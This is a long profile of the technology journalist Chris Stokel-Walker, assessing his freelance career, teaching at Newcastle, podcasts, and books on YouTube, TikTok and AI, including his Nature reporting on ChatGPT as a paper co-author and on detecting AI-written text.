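# Chris Stokel-Walker: technology journalist and author

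## A freelance career in reporting, broadcasting and teaching

Chris Stokel-Walker is a British freelance technology journalist who writes for newspapers and magazines in the UK and the United States. The outlets listed in his Newcastle University staff profile, *Chris Stokel-Walker*, include The New York Times, the BBC, The Guardian, The Economist, Wired and New Scientist. He lectures in journalism at the university and comments on technology for radio and television. He has written four books, on YouTube, TikTok, artificial intelligence and the history of the internet.

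Much of Stokel-Walker's reporting is about platforms, which are online services such as YouTube and TikTok that host material made by their users and select what each viewer sees. The people who make that material, often for a living, are called creators. More recently he has covered generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of generative AI that learns to predict and produce text. He also makes freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are requests to UK public bodies for information they hold, under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. He used one to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, who was then the UK's technology secretary.

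A freelance journalist sells work to several publications without being on the staff of any. The journalist usually proposes a story to an editor in a short message called a pitch, and an editor who wants the story commissions it, which means agreeing to buy it. *Polish up your pitches with these tips and advice from seasoned freelance journalists*, on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, recommends checking whether a pitch contains a story or only an idea before sending it. Editors look for some research, a clear angle and access to the people the journalist will need to interview, so freelancers do a good part of the work before anyone has agreed to pay for it.

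### Early writing and editing

Stokel-Walker comes from the North of England, according to the notes to his interview on the podcast Uncommon. Most of his recent biographies credit him with more than a decade in journalism, but none gives a starting year. His earliest books were short. His contributor biography on the Daily Dot, an American site about internet culture, lists four of them: *Confessions of a Freelancer*, *The Revolution Will Be Tweeted*, *African Lions* and *ODB v FBI*. It also describes him as a technology reporter who appears regularly in The Guardian and the New Statesman. The biography omits his 2019 book, *YouTubers*, so it probably predates that book.

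Of his early titles, *Confessions of a Freelancer* is the one most relevant to how he earned his living. The publisher's blurb on Apple's *Confessions of a Freelancer* page offers ten confessions "for the price of a cheeseburger", along with his own mistakes and frank advice on how to succeed. One customer review called it a good cheap read about the ugly side of the trade. Later biographies leave out all the early titles. Agor's *Chris Stokel-Walker* counts four books, starting with *YouTubers*, as is now usual.

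He has also worked as an editor. Newcastle University lists him as a former deputy editor of The Northern Correspondent, a quarterly magazine of narrative journalism (long reported pieces told as stories) about the North East of England. Its editor, Ian Wylie, launched it after a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign in April 2014, so Stokel-Walker cannot have started there much earlier. Explaining the launch to Stack in *Behind the scenes* (2015), Wylie called the region's media "pretty thin". Local BBC and radio stations did the basics, he said, but hardly anyone was publishing more reflective or literary reporting. Through teaching he had also met talented people who wanted to stay in the North East and had concluded that it had too few openings for them.

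The magazine aimed to be the New Yorker of Newcastle, which magCulture considered fighting talk in *Out now*. The first issue ran to 88 pages and included photographs from Syria, memories of joyriders and a piece on Iranians living locally. The magazine was hard to sell at five pounds a copy, because the region's main magazine publishers relied on advertising and gave theirs away, which had led readers to see magazines as disposable. Wylie responded by holding a public discussion at the launch of each issue, with contributors and interviewees on the panel. Protesters once came to a launch and accused the magazine of being middle class, so he tracked down their leader and ran a feature on their concerns in the next issue. By December 2015 the sixth issue was about to go to the printers. It is unclear how much of this Stokel-Walker did, since Wylie speaks in the interview for the magazine as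 a whole.

Less is recorded about the other two editing jobs, which Newcastle University lists without dates. Stokel-Walker was the editor of FFWD, a publication from the blogging company Medium that covered online video. He later wrote about the subject at length in *YouTubers*. He was also interim editor at Apolitical, which runs a learning platform for public servants around the world. Spending time among civil servants may have helped him when he later sent FOI requests to government departments.

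### Finding and selling stories

Many outlets have bought his work, and the ones named in his biographies have changed over the years. In 2020 the notes to the podcast episode *A Digital Star is Born* listed Wired, the BBC, The Telegraph, The Guardian, Newsweek and The Economist. Later biographies lean more towards the big American newspapers, and neither Tech Policy Press nor Agor includes Newsweek. The Tech Policy Press contributor page *Chris Stokel-Walker* lists the Wall Street Journal first, and Agor's biography starts with The New York Times and The Washington Post, followed by Fast Company and the British Medical Journal.

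Inverse's *Chris Stokel-Walker* lists the same ten publications as Agor, in the same order, and adds that he is "one of the globe's most prolific freelance journalists". Both lists appear to come from a single publicity text, so the two biographies do not confirm each other. The articles themselves are better evidence than these lists, which also don't show whether a newspaper has bought two articles from him or fifty.

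Stokel-Walker wrote several short pieces for The Daily Dot. On 29 September 2022 he reported on businesses that alleged PayPal had held up millions in funds for years. Some had run out of money while they waited. On 20 October he wrote about Gmail users who had noticed their spam filters getting worse, and whether US Republicans might be partly responsible. In January 2023 he reported that people were bombarding the UK Treasury with transgender flag emojis as a protest, which they saw as the only one open to them. A year later he interviewed Hannah Witton, a YouTuber who made sex education videos, about winding down her channel.

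His undated work for The Daily Beast is nearly all about YouTube. In one article, Chase Ross, a creator, says he feels transgender people and others are losing advertising income from their videos because their lives do not fit a straight, white norm. In another, a user fears the company has let in scammers who profit at creators' expense. A third describes famous YouTubers leaving as the work wears them down and the platform changes direction.

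Most of these stories start with people who depend on a technology company's service and have a grievance about it, so they rely heavily on what those people say. Ross's remark is about how things feel to him, and the PayPal headline uses the word "allege"; neither on its own establishes what the company did or why. Almost every reader knows the companies, which must help a freelance who has to interest a business editor one week and a culture editor the next.

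Some of his material presumably comes from readers, because the Tom's Hardware page *Chris Stokel-Walker* lists his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and invites tips. He also writes service journalism. In November 2025, on his Bluesky profile, *Chris Stokel-Walker* (2025), he shared a piece for BBC Science Focus in which cybersecurity experts suggest seven ways to protect personal data. The UK's Online Safety Act had drawn attention to VPNs, services that hide where a user is connecting from, and the article looked at what people could do without one. In his profile, he describes his beat as "the sparks that happen when the online and offline worlds collide".

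He has talked about the trade in several interviews. The most direct, Freelancing for Journalists' *An interview with Chris Stokel-Walker* (2022), is a July episode of a podcast by Lily Canter and Emma Wilkinson, both experienced freelances. It covers the move from articles to books and the importance of ideas that are both relevant and timeless. Combining the two is difficult because an article sells on something that has just happened, while a book may be published a year or more after it is proposed and must stay worth reading for some time after that. The difficulty is greater for technology writers than for most, since the company a book is about can change its owner, rules or popularity before publication. On Uncommon he discussed the lessons of his early career, the state of journalism, how he writes a book and the UK energy crisis.

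### Teaching at Newcastle

Stokel-Walker is a lecturer at Newcastle and teaches journalism alongside his reporting. The claim that he holds a PhD in journalism rests on one line in his Tom's Hardware contributor biography, which doesn't name a thesis or awarding university. His profiles at the university and Tech Policy Press don't mention a doctorate.

Outside the lecture room, Stokel-Walker helps to run JesmondLocal, a news site written by the university's student volunteers. Jesmond is a residential district near the centre of Newcastle with a large student population. The site is "hyperlocal", which Newcastle University's *Opportunities for Media & Journalism Students* defines as news of the street where a person lives or works. Enthusiastic amateurs run most such sites, but two professional journalists edit JesmondLocal, while the students research and write as "citizen reporters". One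 of the editors is Ian Wylie of The Northern Correspondent, so Stokel-Walker has worked with him on at least two publications. Wylie says in *Journalist • Editor • Publisher • Broadcaster • Educator* that he has been recruiting a dozen volunteers for the site since 2010.

JesmondLocal's stories are small, and some are awkward for the people who write them. Its *Tag Archives* includes a report on two councillors, James Coles and Philip Browne, who wanted landlords of shared houses to pay more for their licences. They argued that the city council's licensing department needed the money and that the number of students was putting pressure on Jesmond. Any student reporting that story was part of the group they were complaining about. Another article, from a Covid lockdown, covered a rent campaign. Two private providers of student accommodation had agreed to the students' union's request for discounts,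 and tenants in privately owned houses were being advised to approach their own landlords.

Other pieces are gentler, such as *Newcastle University students help Keep Jesmond Clean*, for which the community reporter Loujane Alasi interviewed the president of a student society about a litter pick. The work offers training that a classroom exercise does not, because the councillor or landlord in a story lives nearby, is likely to read it, and can complain if it is wrong. The students also finish with published work under their own names, which is useful when they start pitching to editors who have never heard of them.

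### Broadcasting and events

Stokel-Walker describes himself on Bluesky as a journalist and author who "increasingly also talks on TV and radio". Tom's Hardware lists the BBC, CNN, ABC and Times Radio among the broadcasters that call on him to explain technology news. This work differs from reporting because a guest on a news channel has a few minutes to give the background to a story, usually one that other people have broken, and finds out nothing new.

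He has also presented longer programmes, including the BBC Radio 4 documentaries *Everyone's a Star* (2020) and *Artificial Implosion* (2023). He then hosted *Techtonic* (2023), a podcast series for ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. Christopher Hooton and Nicola Kelly produced it. A trailer came out on 28 July 2023. The first full episode, which My Podcast Data dates to 6 August, was an interview with Eddie Perez, a former head of election integrity at Twitter, about how deepfakes and synthetic audio might affect the 2024 American elections. Eleven more episodes followed by 20 December, most of them 30 to 45 minutes long.

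Episodes usually featured one guest who had been close to the events. Chris Moran, who was in charge of editorial innovation at The Guardian, described learning that ChatGPT had attributed a nonexistent article to his newspaper. Karla Ortiz, an artist who has drawn for Marvel and HBO, talked about suing three generative AI companies for copyright infringement. Eric Meyer, the owner and editor of a small newspaper in Kansas, recalled the morning in August 2023 when police raided his home looking for evidence against one of his reporters. In *Techtonic tracked by TikTok*, the Financial Times reporter Christina Criddle said a TikTok representative had phoned to tell her that some of the company's staff had used the app to track her. Stokel-Walker already knew the company well from writing *TikTok Boom*.

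ARTICLE 19 campaigns for a cause, as do several of the guests. Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, who appeared in the episode on AI and inequality, has long campaigned for equality in technology, and Ortiz was in the middle of a lawsuit. Their first-hand accounts are worth hearing, but an interview series like this does not put the allegations to the companies and publish their replies, as a reported article would. The series appears to be over. ARTICLE 19 described the December episode, on how to verify information about the war between Israel and Hamas, as the last one, although Newcastle University's profile still lists Stokel-Walker as the host.

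He also chairs panel discussions and hosts live events. SXSW London's page about him, *Chris Stokel-Walker*, describes him as a journalist for The Times and The Sunday Times. Newcastle University and Tom's Hardware both call him a freelancer, so the newspapers are more likely his clients than his employers.

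## Books about YouTube, TikTok and the internet

Stokel-Walker had been reporting on YouTube for more than five years when he published a full-length book about it. He said in The Next Web's *'YouTubers' author Chris Stokel-Walker on how to fix the world's biggest video platform* (2019) that he had looked for an authoritative history of the site and found none. He had contacts from his news reporting, and for the book he also travelled to conventions and training schools. He did more than 100 interviews, according to the publisher's announcement, Canbury Press' *Landmark book on YouTube out in May 2019* (2019), including some with managers, producers and advertisers whom viewers never see.

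Stokel-Walker said in ResponseSource's *Journalist as author* that he was used to turning a digital story around in an hour or two. He handed in a first draft of *YouTubers* in December 2017, and the book came out on 2 May 2019 after a good deal of updating. YouTube's competition changed in the meantime. He said in Vuelio's *What's next for YouTube and influencer culture?* that Facebook looked capable of taking over online video when he began. By the summer of 2019, he thought the threat came from TikTok and from Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. The book still has a chapter called "Online video war: YouTube v Facebook".

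*The History of the Internet in Byte-Sized Chunks* (Michael O'Mara, 2023), one of his later books, should be less affected by such changes. It is a popular history, so only its coverage of recent events can go out of date quickly.

### YouTubers

*YouTubers: How YouTube Shook Up TV and Created a New Generation of Stars* (2019) is about the people who make a living from YouTube and the businesses that have grown up around them. Stokel-Walker's main argument is that a site for amateurs has become an entertainment industry in which the performers have little security or say. According to the publisher, his interviewees include KSI, a British creator who fought the American YouTuber Logan Paul in a pay-TV boxing match; the brothers Hank and John Green, who make the Vlogbrothers videos; and the British YouTuber Emma Blackery.

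YouTube's power over creators starts with its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos to offer each viewer. Stokel-Walker told The Next Web that it is designed to keep people watching for longer and draws on their search history, location, gender and device. Outsiders know only part of how it works, from academic papers that YouTube has released. He argued that creators who need to hold attention drift towards extremes, such as climbing a skyscraper or promoting a conspiracy theory. One chapter of the book deals with Monalisa Perez, who shot her boyfriend while making a video. Another, on burnout, describes an exhausting round-the-clock job that damages creators' mental and physical health.

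Advertising income is also unreliable. YouTube eventually cut off advertising money from extremists and hoaxers, part of an upheaval that creators called the "adpocalypse". Stokel-Walker follows creators as they look for money and bargaining power elsewhere. Some sell merchandise or take payments from fans through the website Patreon. Others, fed up with low earnings, turned to the Internet Creators Guild, an attempt at a kind of trade union.

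Stokel-Walker told The Next Web that YouTube "only answers really to advertisers". Creators had complained to him that advertisers came first, and people on the business side said that even they were rarely heard without a big advertiser's backing. He added that during two years of scandals, YouTube was reluctant to act until an advertiser threatened to leave, "and then things happen overnight". Disney, for example, pulled its advertising in February 2019 over videos that exploited children. This pattern is good evidence that advertisers can make YouTube act quickly, but weaker evidence that it answers only to them, because problems YouTube fixed early would never have become scandals. Stokel-Walker acknowledged that the company probably does try to deal with problems early.

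His chapter on Jake Paul, Logan's younger brother, shows how he writes a profile. Paul left Ohio for the West Coast at 17, became famous on the six-second video app Vine and moved to YouTube when Vine closed in late 2016. He rented a house in Beverly Grove, California, for $17,000 a month, where he doused furniture in lighter fluid and burned it in the empty swimming pool. The neighbours threatened a class action, but Paul left in October 2017 because he could no longer film in the building without a permit and risked six months in jail if he did. He moved to a $6.9 million mansion in Calabasas with Team 10, a changing group of YouTubers who, as Stokel-Walker understood it, had signed contracts giving Paul a cut of their earnings.

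Stokel-Walker went through 50 videos that the Paul brothers uploaded in February and March 2018, more than six hours of material, and counted how often they mentioned their merchandise. They did so once every 142 seconds on average, or roughly three times per video. One of Jake's Christmas songs opens by repeating "Buy dat merch" seven times. Forbes put his earnings for 2018 at $21.5 million before fees and tax. The count supports the impression that these videos are long advertisements. Stokel-Walker must have added it while updating the book, since the videos are later than the first draft. The Pauls are a poor guide to how most creators live, though. The chapter on Eniyah Rana, a Muslim vlogger who makes a full-time living from a small and devoted audience, is probably more useful for that.

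Although the book features unhappy creators, Stokel-Walker told Vuelio that he saw the rise of YouTube and influencers as a "net positive" because it let more people into the media. To address the scandals, he suggested that YouTube behave more like television and favour vetted performers and professional companies. He admitted that this was robbing the site of its soul. Vetting would also reduce the benefit he saw in YouTube by keeping out some newcomers.

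Two short independent reviews of the book are favourable. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, rates *YouTubers* 8, calls it eye-opening and says it has concrete examples. A reader on NetGalley, a site for advance reviews, gave it 4.2 stars and felt the conclusion could have been stronger, but accepted that YouTube was too new for anyone to predict its course. They also thought that policing videos only suppresses problems that originate in people.

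On publication day Stokel-Walker told ResponseSource that he wanted to find another medium for the story, "perhaps broadcast". His Radio 4 documentary *Everyone's a Star* followed in 2020.

### TikTok Boom

*TikTok Boom*, which Canbury Press published in July 2021, has a similar structure. Short chapters on the company alternate with profiles of creators, among them Joe Allington, an 88-year-old from the English Midlands with four million followers. The book's larger subject is in its original subtitle, *China's Dynamite App and the Superpower Race for Social Media*. Stokel-Walker presents TikTok as the first Chinese platform to succeed worldwide, after decades in which Chinese firms mostly made goods designed by Western companies.

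He attributes much of TikTok's growth to its algorithm. Older social networks relied on a "social graph", the accounts a person follows. TikTok uses a "content graph", a record of the videos that person has engaged with, so a clip by an unknown can reach millions. Yazmin How, who runs TikTok's UK editorial team, told him that videos go viral from accounts with "maybe, like, 50 fans". In Cult of Mac's *TikTok Boom tells how video-sharing app blew up the App Store*, he explained that the system learns so fast because someone might watch six to ten YouTube videos in an hour but 60 to 500 on TikTok, and each one provides more information about their tastes. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had also been training the algorithm since 2012 on its news app, Toutiao.

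TikTok's growth also depended on money and timing. In India, ByteDance filled the app with fake accounts to spread videos its staff found entertaining, paid Instagram influencers thousands of dollars to join, and then bought advertising to drive downloads. Kaya Yurieff of The Information highlighted this material and wrote that Stokel-Walker had gone further than any other journalist in capturing the work behind TikTok's popularity. In the West, ByteDance gained an existing audience by buying Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app, in November 2017 and merging it into TikTok the following August. It also learned from Vine, which had lost its stars by not paying them enough, and set up a fund for creators.

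The pandemic then left people stuck at home and wanting entertainment. It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed, but lockdowns probably sped up growth that was well under way. TikTok already had 200 million users in India when the government banned it there in June 2020, only a few months into the pandemic.

Stokel-Walker describes ByteDance as a company that prefers to stay out of sight in the West. He portrays its founder, Zhang Yiming, as measured, driven and "even a little dull", a believer in delayed gratification who started his own company when many of his peers were content to work for established ones. In the book, he values ByteDance at about $180 billion, but on the day it came out he told Cult of Mac that estimates ran from $400 billion to $600 billion.

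### Whether TikTok is a security threat

"Should you worry about TikTok? Not really," Stokel-Walker writes, at least not in the way the angriest politicians suggest. *Book Review*, a long blog post by a content moderation researcher, explains his reasoning more fully. Stokel-Walker accepts that some engineering and technical data goes back to China but concludes that the app is no "sleeper-agent". He worries more about the algorithm and control of what people see. There is evidence that TikTok sought to remove political material about Uyghur Muslims, Tibet, Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. Its Chinese sister app, Douyin, has a "positive energy" page that promotes the Communist Party.

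Some people judged the risk to be even smaller. American companies collect the same intimate data, and scandals have shown that they can't always be trusted with it. Several cybersecurity experts had analysed TikTok without finding that it passed information to Chinese spies. People who took this view saw Donald Trump's attempt to ban the app in 2020 as mostly political, as TikTok itself argued when it sued him. Stokel-Walker has some sympathy with them. He told Cult of Mac that Trump, with Joe Biden hardly campaigning in person, had found "an expedient opponent", and that people cleverer than him had looked for a smoking gun and failed to find one. But a test can establish only what an app is doing at the time, and the worry about China was always partly that Beijing might give ByteDance orders later.

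The best evidence on the other side emerged after the book was published. In 2022 the journalist Emily Baker-White reported that TikTok was not sealing off Americans' data from ByteDance, although it claimed to be. *Information Looking for People* (Barrett, 2026), a review of her book on TikTok, recounts how ByteDance's internal investigators then used her TikTok account to track her movements and communications, although company representatives had sworn to Congress that no such thing could happen. They also targeted Christina Criddle, the Financial Times reporter who appeared on *Techtonic*. ByteDance apologised and fired a handful of employees. Baker-White concluded that there was "little meaningful distinction" between TikTok and its parent company.

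Those investigators were working for ByteDance, and Barrett doesn't report that the Chinese government received what they found, so the smoking gun Stokel-Walker had in mind is still missing. But the episode weakens his reassurance, because it shows that ByteDance could use the app to track individuals, did so when it suited the company, and gave false assurances about it. If Beijing demanded the same information, little would protect it except ByteDance's willingness to refuse, and the company has a record of complying with censorship orders in China.

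Stokel-Walker also reviewed Baker-White's book, in *Endless Scroll*, for the Literary Review. He acknowledged that her scoops had repeatedly embarrassed a company trying to convince the West that it was harmless. But he opened by writing that TikTok "was never meant to be a geopolitical pawn", and he described both the fears of Trump and the "anti-China hawks" and China's satisfaction at having an answer to American dominance. He still seems to see the dispute mainly as a contest between governments.

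Biden later signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. Trump, by then a supporter of the app, defied the law and in January 2026 brokered a new ownership structure. By late February, according to Barrett, ByteDance held 19.9% of the US operation. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX had 15% each, and several other firms held the rest. Barrett believes the risk of Chinese exploitation continues. He also cites evidence that since the deal TikTok has been blocking criticism of the White House's immigration policies.

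Stokel-Walker's emphasis on the algorithm remains relevant. Complaints about the new owners largely concern what users are allowed to see. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommendations, autoplay and endless scroll make its design addictive and break EU law, which TikTok denies. He was also right to expect the argument to continue under Biden. The "superpower race" in his original subtitle fits the American app less well now that ByteDance doesn't own most of the shares, but the publisher had already dropped the phrase from the July 2023 paperback of *TikTok Boom*, which is subtitled *The Inside Story of the World's Favourite App*.

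### Reviews of TikTok Boom

The New Statesman, a magazine Stokel-Walker has written for, reviewed the book in July 2021. In *How TikTok conquered the world*, Manavis (2021) thought he had explained the app's growth clearly. Her main criticism was that "technology outpaces publishing". After he finished writing, TikTok had raised its maximum video length, once 15 seconds, to three minutes. She also found that the viral clips he cites as turning points often lost their significance on the page, like a long story that ends with "I guess you had to be there." Anyone writing about short videos faces this problem, and updating the facts in a later edition would not solve it.

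*Book Review* praises the book more but also criticises it in more detail. The reviewer, who had been deeply suspicious of TikTok, calls it an exemplar of long-form journalism and praises its accessible explanation of how the app works. He objects that Stokel-Walker switches between percentages and phrases like "four in 10", and he wanted some engagement with academic theories of global media. He also asks why Facebook or Google, with all their data, could not build an equally good algorithm. Stokel-Walker's comparison of how many videos people watch in an hour partly answers this.

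The reviewer's most serious question was whether friendly PR people had nudged the story towards the positive, since ByteDance had been unusually open with Stokel-Walker as part of a charm offensive. He did not accuse the author of bias. In his acknowledgements, Stokel-Walker thanks TikTok's PR team for access to key members of staff, but he also thanks dozens of current and former employees who spoke anonymously. The book also reports on fake accounts in India, which no PR department would have volunteered. The reviewer's doubt applies more strongly to the book's verdict on security, which relied heavily on an absence of evidence at a company that was later caught giving false assurances.

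## Reporting on generative AI and writing a book about it

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Stokel-Walker was reporting on its effects within weeks. His news story *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) ran in the 26 January issue of Nature, the science journal, and a longer feature followed two weeks later. His Radio 4 documentary *Artificial Implosion* is from the same year, and his book *How AI Ate the World* came out in May 2024.

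### ChatGPT as a co-author

Stokel-Walker found at least four papers and preprints (papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them) that credited a chatbot as an author. He asked the people responsible how this had happened, and their answers had little in common.

Nurse Education in Practice credited ChatGPT as an author of an editorial by mistake. Roger Watson, the journal's editor-in-chief, said he had missed the credit because editorials go through a different system from research papers, and that he would correct it. Alex Zhavoronkov, the head of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, credited ChatGPT on purpose in an article for Oncoscience. He said his company had already published more than 80 papers that generative AI tools had produced. He also said the journal had peer-reviewed the article at his request, but the journal did not respond, so his account is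 unconfirmed. A preprint about medical education listed ChatGPT among its 12 authors, and the corresponding author did not reply. Richard Sever, a co-founder of the site that hosted the preprint, compared the credit to earlier attempts to list pets and fictional people as authors, which he saw as a problem of checking rather than policy.

The remaining paper credited GPT-3, an earlier model, although the story's opening line gives all four credits to ChatGPT. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a neurobiologist in Gothenburg, wrote it with GPT-3 and posted it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. One journal rejected it after review. Another accepted it after she rewrote it, with GPT-3 still listed as an author. On Stokel-Walker's own evidence, ChatGPT had three credits, one of which was about to be removed.

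The editors and publishers he contacted agreed that a chatbot could not be an author, because an author has to answer for the work. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of Nature, said that such accountability "cannot be effectively applied to LLMs". (Nature's news team works independently of its journal editors.) Holden Thorp, who runs the Science journals, went further and said that using AI-generated text without proper citation could count as plagiarism. Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office, speaking for himself, explained the reasoning most clearly. An author must make a significant scholarly contribution, which he thought a chatbot might manage, but must also be able to agree to the role and take responsibility for at least part of the study, which is where he said the idea "hits a roadblock".

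This argument does not depend on how well a chatbot writes, so better models do not weaken it. Skipper wanted scientists to declare their use of LLMs in the methods or acknowledgements where appropriate, but readers have to trust them to do so.

### What scientists did with it

In *The promise and peril of generative AI*, Stokel-Walker and Richard Van Noorden (2023), a features editor at Nature, looked at how researchers were using the tools. Two computational biologists, Casey Greene and Milton Pividori, had asked GPT-3 to revise three of their papers. Each revision took about five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, and in one paper the model spotted a wrong reference to an equation. Hafsteinn Einarsson, a computer scientist in Iceland, was using ChatGPT for slides, exams and coursework problems. Kareem Carr, a PhD student at Harvard, was less impressed. He asked it for 20 ways to approach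 a research question and got gibberish plus one useful idea, a statistical term he hadn't come across.

The feature briefly explains why the tools make mistakes. An LLM learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of online text, some of it false or out of date. It responds to a prompt by generating plausible text word by word. Its mistakes are therefore as fluent as the rest of its output, and LLMs at the time often invented references. Experts who can check the answers may still save time, but other people may not notice the mistakes. In December 2022, Stack Overflow temporarily banned ChatGPT because persuasive wrong answers were flooding the programmers' site. Some of the explanation has dated, since chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find. The two journalists had noted that companies were already working on this.

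The figures they cite on detecting AI text are more striking than the feature makes them look. OpenAI said its newest detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. In a class of 100 where ten students had used ChatGPT for an essay, the detector would catch two or three of them and wrongly flag about eight of the other 90. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, told the journalists that a university might need more evidence than a detector result before accusing anyone.

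Watermarking looked more promising. In a method from the University of Maryland, random numbers determine a list of plausible words from which the model must choose at certain points in the text. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a statistical test can find it, and removing it would require changing more than half the words. Nature corrected the feature because it had misrepresented Aaronson's view of how accurate watermarks are. He thought a false alarm was possible but extremely unlikely.

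OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind declined to be interviewed, so the feature relies on people who used the systems and people who objected to them. The objectors included Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist who had urged academics not to use or advertise such products. Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law at Newcastle University, thought existing law, with slight changes, would cover much of what was needed.

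### A blockbuster in three years

That summer, while Hollywood's writers were on strike partly over AI, Stokel-Walker asked people in the business for their predictions in *When Will AI Generate a Hollywood Blockbuster?* The headline on the site Inverse answered "Give It About Three Years," quoting Irena Cronin, who runs a consultancy, but her three-year estimate was not for a blockbuster. She expected a fully AI-generated film within a year, though a poor one, and thought one on the level of a 1990s independent film might be possible in about three years. She expected one good enough for Netflix or Apple in five years at most.

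The article's other forecasts also predict different things. Nathan Lands, the founder of an AI company, thought it would take three to five years, "probably closer to five", before someone could type in a request and get a fantastic film. Stephen Parker, of the Detroit video company Waymark, said three years, without much confidence. He had more reason than most to be cautious, because his team had just needed more than seven contractors and three and a half months to make a 12-minute film from images generated with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The system produced emotional shots of dogs more easily than of people, and it could not keep a room at the United Nations looking the same from one shot to the next. The team had a transponder pass between the characters so that viewers would feel they were watching one story.

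The three-year forecast in the headline, from the summer of 2023, had proved wrong by the summer of 2026. Frank Landymore of Futurism, looking back in 2026 at a similar prediction by the film director Joe Russo, wrote that nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas, although film-makers were using AI behind the scenes. Cronin's own forecast is harder to judge because the level of a 1990s independent film has no exact definition, though Landymore also thought AI was nowhere near able to generate an entire film of any quality. Her five-year forecast, like Lands's, runs until 2028.

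The obstacle may be more than technical. Siegler, who comments on technology at Spyglass, doubts that an AI-generated film will soon be a true hit, even though AI songs have been, because a film takes two hours of someone's time and a song takes three minutes. Stokel-Walker's article is better than its headline, which suggests a prediction that Cronin never made.

### How AI Ate the World

*Introduction to How AI Ate the World* (Stokel-Walker, 2024) opens with several paragraphs on the "incredible journey" of AI, which Stokel-Walker then reveals were written by ChatGPT. He had given it six bullet points from his book contract and asked for a chapter plan, which was reasonable but vague. Then he typed "Please write chapter one." ChatGPT produced the 593 words in two minutes, and he printed them unedited. He had also used Microsoft's image generator for cover ideas, making one of a planet devouring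 the world's knowledge and 14 more in 15 minutes, before a human designed the real cover. He promises readers that AI did not write the rest of the book.

Stokel-Walker calls the passage imprecise and full of generalisations but right "at a broad sweep". This is a little generous, because ChatGPT credited Stanford researchers with the first program to understand natural language, in the 1960s, whereas the best-known early programs of that kind, STUDENT and ELIZA, came from MIT. A reader new to the subject has no way of spotting this, a danger he and Van Noorden had described in Nature.

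The first chapter is about a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, made with the image generator Midjourney, which fooled many people. From there Stokel-Walker goes back to Alan Turing and the Dartmouth conference, where John McCarthy and others gave the field its name. Tech Observer's *How AI Ate The World Review*, by the Indian journalist Mohd Ujaley, describes the history as a rivalry between symbolic AI, in which programmers write down rules, and neural networks, which learn from examples. The publisher's description mentions Cold War projects in machine translation and the government cuts that nearly ended the field, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The story then speeds up with OpenAI, its partnership with Microsoft and the competition for chips.

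The later chapters are organised by subject, including work, art and music, disinformation, bias and energy. According to Canbury Press, Stokel-Walker interviewed people at Google and OpenAI and workers who had lost their jobs to chatbots. Tech Observer's reviewer concluded from these chapters that AI changes tasks before it changes whole professions. He added that it can make some kinds of work worth less and create new outsourced digital jobs, while the owners of the infrastructure collect most of the gains. He thought Stokel-Walker was fair to both sides on art but clear about how unequal they are, since an AI company can take in years of an illustrator's work and the illustrator can do little about it.

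### Reviews and publicity

The publisher bills the book as "UKTN Technology Book of the Year", but UKTN's *The best technology books of 2024* (2024) ranked it third of ten, behind Dana Mattioli's book on Amazon and Neil Lee's on innovation. The editor called it "gloriously succinct" and could not think of anything it missed. The publisher quotes this praise but omits the complaint that follows, that Stokel-Walker had committed "the ultimate journalistic crime" by pasting in a passage from ChatGPT. The editor disliked both the passage's wording and the device of including it. Stokel-Walker's profile at Tech Policy Press says, more accurately, that UKTN named the book "one of its best technology books of the year".

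Ujaley, however, thought the ChatGPT opening was effective because it makes readers face how competent such text can look. His review is the most thorough of the independent ones, and it is favourable, with reservations. He found the book overcrowded, with too little room for bias and global inequality, and wanted more on countries such as India. He also noticed that it hardly mentions Anthropic's Claude. That gap was forgivable in May 2024, but it dates the book, much as TikTok's longer videos dated *TikTok Boom*.

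On Goodreads, 34 of the book's 40 ratings are four or five stars. The most useful criticism comes from a reader who thought the first quarter excellent but said that the coverage of events after 2000 became "brief, tenuously-linked vignettes", many about ordinary users of AI, and that the book reached no firm conclusions. Another reader gave it one star for much the same reason. Both liked the history best, and Ujaley made a similar complaint about overcrowding, so the weakness is probably real.

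A third reader caught a factual error. Stokel-Walker writes that the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside, beat Benjamin Franklin "two years before he became US President". Franklin never held that office. He did become president of Pennsylvania's executive council in 1785, two years after he is supposed to have played the machine, which may explain the mistake. The error does little harm to the argument, but it is awkward in a book marketed on what a human brain can do.

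Much of the other praise reaches readers only through the publisher's marketing copy, which quotes a line each from The Daily Telegraph and the Evening Standard, along with endorsements from people in the field, including Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, whom Stokel-Walker has interviewed as an expert. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the book essential reading "whether or not you agree" with its solutions. Hendrix (2024), in *AI: Past, Present, and Future with Chris Stokel-Walker*, introduced a podcast interview about the book by saying that Stokel-Walker's byline always draws him in.

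### Jobs, energy and extreme risks

Stokel-Walker gave his opinions most freely in January 2025, on the podcast Pod Save the UK. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just announced a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. In Crooked Media's *Facts versus F-wits* (2025), Stokel-Walker called the plan a "weird U-turn" from the AI safety summit that the previous government had held at Bletchley Park. Ministers had accepted 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations outright, and two of the other three concerned copyright. This worried him as a writer because companies train their models on work like his, often with little regard for copyright law.

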